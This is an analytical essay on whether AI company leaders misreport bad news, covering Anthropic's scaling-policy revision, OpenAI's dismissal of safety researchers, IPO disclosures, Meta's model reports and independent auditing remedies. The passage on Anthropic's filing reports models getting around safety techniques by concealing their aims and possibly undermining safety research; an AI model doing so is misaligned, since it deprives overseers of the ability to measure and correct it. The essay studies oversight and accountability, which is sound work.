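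In the four disclosures from the summer of 2026, companies did not tell investors that AI was falling short or that the money spent on it would not be recovered. These disclosures are therefore strong evidence against a general habit of concealing danger, but they provide little evidence about whether leaders conceal disappointing results.

### Rules that changed before they could bind

Keeping a rule that has become burdensome tests a company's candour, as publishing bad news does. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained such a rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The rewritten policy of 24 February 2026 kept only part of that promise.

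| | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate safeguards aren't ready | Pause, whatever other companies do | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Required of Anthropic, but largely undefined at the higher levels | Recommended to the whole industry, with separate plans for Anthropic |
| Reports on risk | Overviews of its reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

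Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research or other important fields. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor is close. It promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and it promises to delay until it can match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when Anthropic would lose the most business by pausing.

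Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but passing did not prove they were dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable national intelligence services. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation to Business Insider.

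The argument about careless competitors is reasonable, but it wasn't new. By its own account, Anthropic recognised in 2023 that it might not be able to meet the later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It removed the pause based on a forecast of what a pause would do, when its models were approaching some thresholds. Outsiders can no longer count on Anthropic's promise to stop when stopping is expensive, which is when such a promise is most useful.

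Anthropic made a smaller change even closer to the date a rule took effect. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the security standard that it put into force for its most capable models later that month, dropping the requirement to protect them from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the danger it had in mind came mostly from large numbers of outside users. This may be right, but Anthropic reached the conclusion just before the stricter wording would have taken effect.

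In Anthropic's favour, it announced the February change openly and explained it at length. It could instead have kept the pause and quietly defined the missing safeguards so that they were easy to satisfy. The company says it considered this and decided it would betray the spirit of the policy. The change may also make its reports more accurate. Crossing a threshold is now less likely to stop the company's work, so its staff should feel less of the pressure Karnofsky described to deny that a model has crossed one.

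The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky argued for the revision and wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original promises. But Karnofsky had helped design the original framework from outside, so his case is poor evidence that newcomers find it easier to drop promises that others made. The board that approves such changes also had its own history with the policy.

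OpenAI added a narrower exception to its rules in April 2025. If a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. OpenAI reasons that the competitor's release would already have raised the danger, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. The company must first confirm that the competitor has done this and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not add meaningfully to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

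OpenAI's exception depends on what a competitor has done, whereas Anthropic's revision also covers what competitors might do. OpenAI did not rely on the exception when it released Astra, and justified the release by the strength of its safeguards. But it wrote the exception in the same month that it described its models as "on the cusp" of the High threshold in biology. The timing is equally consistent with OpenAI preparing for its rules to become burdensome and with OpenAI first thinking hard about them when it had to use them.

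### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, and the company replied the next day.

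OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Associated Press reporter Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled.

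In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time and deny being the source of a leak to the press. Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him the problem was the way he did it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

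The two accounts are more compatible than the public argument suggests. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need the written policy, the messages to METR and some idea of how OpenAI had treated similar messages, none of which is public. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to describe sensitive information publicly, even to prove that someone mishandled it.

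The dismissals could discourage candour whatever their reason. The researchers wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal, and that employees could not tell what was allowed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

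In the case of the late-May warning at OpenAI, a team had seen part of the problem, but the people who could have acted on it did not understand what it meant. A researcher who notices something similar now has to weigh the benefit of asking an outside expert against the risk of losing a job, much as the Argentine loan officers weighed their own risks. No public evidence yet shows that anyone at OpenAI has kept quiet as a result, and the researchers' letter is a warning from people with a grievance. But such silence would be hard to detect unless a later investigation found out what staff had known.

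## Is this escalation, or would the same incentives move any company?

Ordinary incentives can explain most of the misleading reports that AI companies have published, and no public comparison shows that a leader's commitment to AI makes those reports more misleading. Commitment may still matter, since these leaders have staked enormous sums and their reputations on AI. But escalation theory is about people who persist with a failing course of action, and AI is succeeding in most respects.

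### What Anthropic's leaders have at stake

Anthropic is the best-documented case because going public in November 2026 required it to publish its finances, its risks and the rules for who controls it. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's reading of the October filing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by then, had $131 billion on hand, and had promised to spend about $800 billion on computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a narrower figure of $417 billion for future leases of computing and infrastructure.

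Anthropic has used up little of its investors' money but has promised to pay a great deal for computing. The promised money isn't a sunk cost if Anthropic can still cancel the contract or rent the machines to someone else. If it can't, it must pay whether or not it uses the machines, so training another model on them costs little extra. If Anthropic kept training models after a bad year for this reason, an outsider could easily mistake it for escalation.

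Whether $800 billion in commitments is too much depends on the revenue forecast. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. The company would need almost 12 years of revenue at that level to cover the commitments, but if revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, the next two years would bring in more than enough. Neither is likely, and a leader and a sceptic could honestly disagree about where between the two growth will fall.

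The founders' personal stakes are also large. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. At the first day's closing price of just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), each stake was worth about $23 billion. Each is about 1.4% of the company, somewhat less than the 2% that *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) reported for Dario Amodei in August. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4.7 billion.

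The founders won't lose control by giving shares away. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Outside shareholders therefore can't remove a chief executive who brings bad news, which should make honesty safer for Amodei. In Argentina, the loan officers who didn't time their bad news were those whose reputations with the bank were already settled. But Amodei's reputation matters to the business as well as to him, and the company lists it among the risks to investors.

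Anthropic's leaders have also publicly committed themselves to building very powerful systems quickly and to doing it safely, and it would be embarrassing to abandon either promise. The company's legal purpose includes the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". In Mowshowitz's reading, its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

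### Is the course failing?

AI has improved too quickly for AI development as a whole to count as a failing course of action. A leader who bet ten years ago that models would keep improving was right, and making the same bet again isn't escalation. Escalation theory can still apply to a single disappointing product, such as Llama 4, if the people who built it judge it more kindly than others would.

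Anthropic's investment could still fail to pay off, but it isn't failing yet. The company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter. The filing also shows a loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz explains that this is an accounting effect, because notes that convert into shares became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose.

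Investors have been less certain. In *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, Nolan (2026) reported on 10 November that AI shares were falling and that some people had talked of a $2 trillion valuation a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's shares then rose 17% on their first day, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. Escalation of commitment would become relevant if growth slowed before the computing bills arrived. Companies with weaker finances may already be closer to that point, but Anthropic's accounts can't show whether they are.

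The theory currently has more relevant evidence on danger than on any other subject. Evidence that nobody can keep powerful models under control would count against the founders' plan to build them safely. Anthropic admits to investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also admits that its models increasingly do its safety research, so misaligned models could undermine that research.

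Readers of the filing disagree about how candid it is. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. Both can be right, because the filing is alarming for a share prospectus but mild given that Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

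If Amodei had talked himself out of believing that AI is dangerous, he would probably sound mild about it everywhere. A company that is frank in interviews and milder with investors is more likely to be adjusting to its audience. But lawyers help write share prospectuses, so the difference in tone may be weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

### The rival explanations

Any company has reasons to hide bad news about its product. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to reveal test results that show their safeguards are inadequate. Someone with no earlier decision to defend would feel the same reluctance. The paper also gives a reason for openness, at least about worrying uses of a model, since a developer that identifies one early can deal with it before it causes an accident or prompts the authorities to intervene.

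Executives who are sincerely optimistic can misreport without any motive to deceive. In their broadest sample, which covers all industries from 1989 to 2001, Schrand and Zechman found that companies with more overconfident executives were more likely to face enforcement for misreporting. One of their measures of overconfidence was how executives handled their stock options. An executive who keeps options she could cash in is risking her own money on the company, which is better evidence of what she believes than an optimistic speech.

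Optimism can persist despite experience, which weakens an objection to this explanation that came up with Musk's self-driving forecasts. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) studied managers who competed repeatedly for rewards and learned each time how they had done compared with their colleagues. The managers still overestimated how well they would do. They also remembered their past results as better than they were, and those with the most flattering memories tended to be the most overconfident.

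But a flattering memory may itself be a form of self-justification. A leader who can't bear to have been wrong might remember a missed forecast as a near miss, then make the next one in good faith. His optimism would be sincere, but escalation would still have helped cause it. Asking whether he believes his forecast therefore can't separate the two explanations. We would need to know whether he remembers his own mistakes more kindly than other people's.

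Leaders may also be optimists because optimists get the job. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, built a mathematical model in which a board that cares only about the company's value is still more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a realistic one. Some made-up numbers show one way this could happen. Suppose five cautious managers each earn the company $30 million, while five overconfident ones each back a project with a 20% chance of earning $100 million and an 80% chance of earning nothing. The overconfident managers' projects are worth only $20 million on average. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 67%:

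1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If the board promotes whoever earned the most, it will choose an overconfident manager two times out of three. A similar selection probably happens among AI companies, because people who thought AI wouldn't progress didn't start one, and investors had little reason to fund founders with modest plans.

In the model, the board also dismisses CEOs who are far too confident. That correction is weaker where founders control many of the votes. The model predicts that overconfident CEOs spend too little on gathering information, which fits badly with Anthropic's decision to search its old test records for unreported break-ins.

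Founders seem to be especially confident. In *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) found that founders at large American companies were more overconfident than professional CEOs, based on both groups' tweets, remarks on earnings calls, profit forecasts and use of stock options. So if a founder's reports are more optimistic than a successor's, the founder may simply be more hopeful by temperament.

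### A rule for when a leader misreports

A simple rule shows what escalation adds to these explanations. A leader misreports when

*G* + *c* > *pL*

*G* is what the leader gains by hiding the bad news, *p* is the chance of exposure, and *L* is the loss if exposed. Misreporting also spares the leader *c*, the personal loss from admitting their own error.

Suppose *G* is 50, *p* is 0.1 and *L* is 600, so the expected loss from misreporting is 60. A successor who had no part in the original decision has a *c* of zero. She would gain 50 and expect to lose 60, so she reports honestly. A founder with a *c* of 15 would gain 65 and expect to lose the same 60, so he misreports.

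With these numbers, the founder and the successor behave differently only if *G* is between 45 and 60. Both report honestly below that range and misreport above it. The result is also sensitive to the chance of exposure. If *p* rises from 10% to 11%, the expected loss becomes 66 and the founder reports honestly too.

At Anthropic, *G* could be very large. A misleading report that raised the share price by 1% would add about $230 million to each co-founder's holding, including $47 million on the shares they plan to keep. If avoiding an admission of error is worth much less to them than that, *c* will rarely change the decision. But someone with billions of dollars may care much more about having been right than about another $47 million.

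A founder can misreport when a successor would not, even if *c* is zero for both. Career concerns belong in *G*, because hiding bad news protects a leader's reputation. The successor's reputation is at less risk, since she can blame the founder. If *G* is 65 for him and 50 for her, they behave as they did in the first example.

Optimism can produce the same difference by lowering a leader's estimate of *p*. Suppose both leaders would gain 50, but the founder expects the next model to fix the problem before anyone notices and puts the chance of exposure at 5%. He expects to lose only 30, so he misreports. A leader who believes the favourable report is true isn't hiding anything, so the rule doesn't apply to him.

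Only escalation needs *c*, but outsiders can't observe *c* directly. They have to look for patterns that the other explanations don't predict.

| Explanation | Founders and successors | Private and public statements | Before and after a public pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Founders judge the same bad news more kindly, even if both were equally hopeful at the start | Founders are too favourable in private as well | Leaders become slower to accept bad news after the pledge |
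| Ordinary incentives | They report alike if they have the same to gain and lose | Public statements are more favourable | Reports change when rewards or penalties change, for example before a share sale |
| Sincere optimism | Whoever is more hopeful reports more favourably | They match | Reports were already favourable before the pledge |
| Selection of optimists | Both are more hopeful than colleagues who didn't get the job | They match | Leaders were already hopeful before they got the job |

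None of these comparisons is enough by itself. Founders can differ from successors because of career concerns or temperament. A leader who is as hopeful in private as in public may be sincerely optimistic or self-deceived. A pledge can also change incentives, because a leader who has promised investors something has more to lose by not delivering it. Private statements would reveal only the self-justification that people do for themselves, because the kind meant to impress others should fade in private.

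A company could run a better test. Suppose two executives each privately give a product a 70% chance of working, and the company picks one of them at random to announce it to the public. After a disappointing trial of the product, the executive who made the announcement privately lowers his estimate to 62%, while the one who stayed silent lowers hers to 50%. If the same thing happened across many such pairs, the announcement would be the likely cause of the 12-point gap. The executives started with the same estimate, the announcers were chosen at random, and neither executive would have much reason to impress anyone with a confidential estimate.

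No AI company has published anything like this. The private statements that have become public from other projects mostly fit ordinary incentives. For example, a Tesla engineer was franker with California's regulator than Musk was with the public, though Musk may have believed what he said.

### Meta before and after its change of AI leadership

Meta comes closest to providing a before-and-after comparison. Its April 2025 reports on Llama 4 are the "before" case. The launch post included a flattering score, and the model card was missing risk scores. That summer Mark Zuckerberg brought in Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group's first model came out on 8 April 2026. Meta published two posts that day, the launch post *Introducing Muse Spark* and *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

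Publishing a post about testing on launch day is a good sign, but it doesn't replace publishing the scores. Meta also continued to make bold claims about ability. In July it wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* that its latest releases brought it closer to its vision of "personal superintelligence". In September, two reports on the next version, 1.3, appeared within hours of each other and differed over what Meta claimed. The headline of Wheatley (2026) was *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, while that of Constantin (2026) was *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, which suggests it is still behind. Any measure of whether Meta exaggerates less than it used to should therefore be based on Meta's own words.

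Bold claims about Muse Spark are consistent with escalation theory, because Wang is responsible for that model. The theory predicts that he would be franker than his predecessors about Llama 4, which he inherited. The one chance to check this came when Meta submitted its own report, covering Llama 4, for the December 2025 transparency index (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The new leaders could have disclosed what the old ones had left out, but Meta's score fell by 29 points. This is only slight evidence against the prediction, because the index doesn't measure how flattering a report is, and people who had worked on Llama 4 may have written Meta's.

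Yann LeCun was much franker about Llama 4. By his own account he had almost no part in it, so he had little to defend. But he was also starting a rival company, which gave him an ordinary reason to criticise the model.

Even if Meta's reports had clearly improved, several other changes could explain it:

- **Zuckerberg stayed.** He had made the bet on AI, and he still runs the company. A new head of AI doesn't remove his reasons to defend it.
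- **The law changed.** The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and California's safety law in January 2026, both after Llama 4 came out. Constantin notes that the European exemption for open-source models doesn't extend to the most advanced ones, so Meta can't escape those duties by letting people download its best models.
- **Exposure became more likely.** Researchers had caught Meta once and were presumably watching for a repeat, and LMArena had tightened its rules. In the misreporting rule, this raises *p* for any leader.
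- **The models differ.** A team with a better model has less need to exaggerate.
- **Failure affects who gets the job.** *Who shall succeed?*, a study of how boards choose chief executives, finds that boards tend to pick a realistic successor after dismissing a chief, but one as confident as the last after an ordinary retirement. If Zuckerberg chose in the same way after Llama 4, the new leader might be franker by temperament.

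Companies that kept their leaders can help separate the effects of new leadership from those of the new laws, because the laws affected them too. OpenAI explained its biology tests far better for Astra in September 2026 than it had for o3 in April 2025, and Sam Altman was chief executive throughout. A similar improvement at Meta would therefore be weak evidence that new leadership caused it. Crediting the new leaders would require evidence that Meta improved more than OpenAI and others did over the same period.

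Google is a different comparison because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, didn't found the company. If the main problem were what leaders personally stand to lose by admitting error, and founders stood to lose the most, Google's safety reports should be better than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which their co-founders run. In spring 2025, Google's report was worse. It came late and covered the least of the STREAM checklist. This suggests that a company can publish a poor safety report without a founder in charge. But Google is only one company, and Pichai has his own decision to defend, since he has promoted AI as Google's future since 2016. So does Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs Google's AI research.

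A fixed retirement age, like the one at India's government-owned banks, would make a better test of escalation than a shake-up after a failed launch. AI founders have no such age limit, and Anthropic's founders keep their controlling share as long as at least three of them remain in the company that holds it.

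## What makes a company's reports more accurate?

The best-supported way to make a company's reports more accurate is to have the facts checked by outsiders whom the company neither chooses nor pays. In an experiment in India, such checks, combined with random rechecks, made false reports about 80% less likely. Stopping rules, reporting standards, laws and protection for staff can also help, but there is less evidence for them, and a rule that attaches serious consequences to bad news can make people slower to report it.

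How well a remedy works also depends on why reports are inaccurate. A higher chance of exposure should make a leader report more honestly if he is hiding bad news to protect the share price, but it won't if he sincerely believes an inflated forecast, because he doesn't think there is anything to expose. If he is justifying an earlier decision, someone else may have to judge the evidence.

### Stopping rules

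A stopping rule specifies, before a project starts, which result will end it or force a change of plan. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw tested this idea on people who were responsible for a losing investment and had to decide how much more to put in. Participants invested less if they had set minimum targets beforehand and understood that missing them would mean a change of policy. They also invested less if the researchers made a bad outcome less threatening to them, or told them that others would judge how they made the decision rather than its outcome. The evidence that this last method works is now weaker, because the failed replication from 2021 that FORRT lists was about accountability.

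A minimum target should work against both escalation and sincere optimism, because people set it before they have a failure to defend. Suppose a manager expects a new product to win 100,000 customers in its first year and agrees to stop if it wins fewer than 50,000. If it wins 30,000, he may still believe that next year will be better, but he has already agreed to stop. The target does less against ordinary incentives, because a manager who wants to keep the project going for the sake of his job can ask for an easy target or count people on free trials as customers.

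Making failure less threatening had done worse in an earlier test on working managers. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, gave a case to 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. In the case, the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale and spent $60,000 of it when the client began to favour a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 would give a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000. That chance is worth $20,000, so the firm should stop.

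Half the employees read that they had approved the spending themselves, and half read that a predecessor had. Some also read that the decision had shown good judgement, and others that it had shown poor judgement. Praise did not make people more willing to stop. They were more willing when a predecessor had approved the spending, but only under some conditions. The effect of praise is hard to isolate because the researchers also described the options differently to the praised and criticised groups, as money saved to one and money lost to the other.

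Staw and Ross had also advised companies to reward honest reporting as much as success. Of their advice, this matters most for model reports, but Barton and colleagues left it out because their experiment dealt with one person at a time and couldn't test how information moves through a whole organisation.

### When a warning makes trouble for the person who gives it

A company can also try to prevent escalation by monitoring its risky projects more closely. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examines a bank that did this with its loans. The bank monitored borrowers more closely if its lenders had rated them as risky. Lenders could avoid this monitoring by giving better ratings, and they became reluctant to rate borrowers as risky.

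A rule like this can be worth having and still make the ratings less accurate. Suppose a bank has 20 bad loans, and its lenders would flag 15 of them if flagging had no consequences. Once flagging a loan brings in monitors, the lenders flag only six. If monitoring saves $50,000 on each flagged loan, the bank gains $300,000. But it now knows about six bad loans instead of 15, and anyone who relies on its ratings is worse informed.

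Capability thresholds create the same problem, because a company's own staff judge whether a model has crossed one and so needs extra safeguards or a delay. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic suggests that staff there feel this pressure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the company's August 2026 report, thezvi argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular result shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for changes made just before a release.

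The loan officers in Argentina couldn't avoid scrutiny in this way, because their bank rotated them on a fixed schedule regardless of the ratings they gave. An AI company could copy this by having outsiders test every major model on a fixed schedule, whether or not its staff think the model is dangerous. Staff would then have less to gain from a reassuring result. This mainly helps with incentives, because a sincerely optimistic tester would still give reassuring results until the outsiders arrived.

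### Who chooses and pays the checker

The strongest evidence on outside checks comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where many industrial plants must have an auditor measure their pollution. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 plants that changed these rules for about half of them, picked at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

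Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable audit.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The rechecks may have mattered a great deal. If inspectors repeat one reading in five, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one of them:

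1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The auditors had not built the plants and had no reason to be hopeful about them, so incentives almost certainly caused their false readings under the old rules. But an independent auditor should help whatever makes a company's reports inaccurate. Even if the company's leader is optimistic or unable to admit a mistake, the auditor will measure what comes out of the chimney.

Credit ratings are an example of what can happen when a client keeps paying its evaluator. Companies pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate how likely the companies are to repay their debts. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana studied loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's rating falls. For example, on a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost nothing, but a downgrade to A− would have cost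 Disney up to $225,000 a year. Because the cost of the next downgrade varies, the researchers could test whether it affected the ratings.

When a downgrade would cost the client one standard deviation more, rating agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to make it in any quarter, which is 26% below the average rate. The downgrades they did make came later. Agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade the clients that could bring them the most business. They were reluctant even after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies were obviously in trouble, so the clients probably had not fooled them.

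The banks that made these loans seem to have known about the bias, since they charged more when a downgrade would be expensive. Funds that bought the loans later mostly did not adjust for it. Similarly, specialists may discount a favourable result in an AI safety report that customers and legislators accept.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting "employee-like access" to the company. Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to leave some things out of their reports but can't veto publication, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).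 Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

METR's funding is closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. METR took no money from Anthropic for its main study of the company, only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It doesn't need the fees either, since funders committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its own list of updates. But METR can't do this work without access that only the companies can give. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Rating agencies have a similar worry about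 losing clients.

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published both its original review and an updated one. An outside evaluator should bring about corrections like this, though the disagreement was about the argument, not whether the model was safe.

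For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen people at Anthropic and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and did, with a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

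Companies don't always redact so much. Earlier in the year, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* noted that, with marked exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. How fast a company's research is moving is probably a more valuable secret than how its agents behave. It is also what governments would most need to know if AI began to improve itself quickly.

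Bot Mutiny also describes a decision that is harder to defend than the redactions. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good practical reason, but a company that can drop a check can avoid an embarrassing result without redacting anything.

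The access also allowed a comparison that outsiders can rarely make, between what a company tells the public and what it writes privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

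A public version that sounds more certain than the private one is more consistent with ordinary incentives than with self-deception. The gap is small, though, and any public summary leaves out some uncertainty.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay of a few weeks could matter a lot if it moved a critical report from before a launch to after it.

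With four assessors, outsiders can notice if one is too lenient, provided that their scopes overlap. OpenAI can also see which is easiest to work with before it decides whom to invite back. Neither company has someone else assign its auditor at random, as the Gujarat experiment did. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations can do the work, but a regulator could at least choose the auditor from a list.

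Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose several protections that these agreements lack or only partly provide, including standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. METR's November study shows why waiting periods are needed. One member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

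The proposal also ranks audits in four levels of assurance. In January 2026, the best existing practice reached only the first. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels. For now, METR and the other assessors depend partly on companies to show them the relevant information.

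Embedded evaluators should help against all three causes of bad reports, since they didn't make the company's decisions and don't own its shares. But they may have biases of their own, because an organisation that raises money to study the dangers of AI has some reason to find dangers, just as the company has some reason not to. Publishing the evidence is the usual protection against both biases, but the redactions make it less effective.

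### What a report has to contain

An honest evaluator can still write a report that nobody can check. STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used on three companies' reports, is meant to prevent this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and other organisations. For each test, a company should explain which danger the test is about and give a sample question with the model's answer. It should also describe how testers scored the answers and elicited the model's abilities, and compare the model with human experts or explain why it can't.

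STREAM also covers how the company reached its conclusion. If possible, the company should state in advance which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability and which would rule it out. It should report what evidence would prove its overall conclusion wrong, how much time staff had to consider the results before release, and whether any of them notably disagreed. If publishing a detail could help someone build a weapon, the company should show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

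Stating in advance what would prove you wrong is like a stopping rule for a conclusion instead of a project. It should help with sincere optimism and self-justification, since both make it easy to explain away a result after seeing it. The best evidence that it works comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other changes may have contributed, such as the easiest discoveries having already been made, but a fall this large is hard to explain without some earlier selective reporting.

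STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could satisfy every item with a test that is far too easy to pass or too badly run to find anything. But readers would have the details they need to notice this.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every evaluation report explain who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The report should also justify its choices and state its assumptions and limits. Readers could then tell whether an evaluation was more like the old system in Gujarat or the new one.

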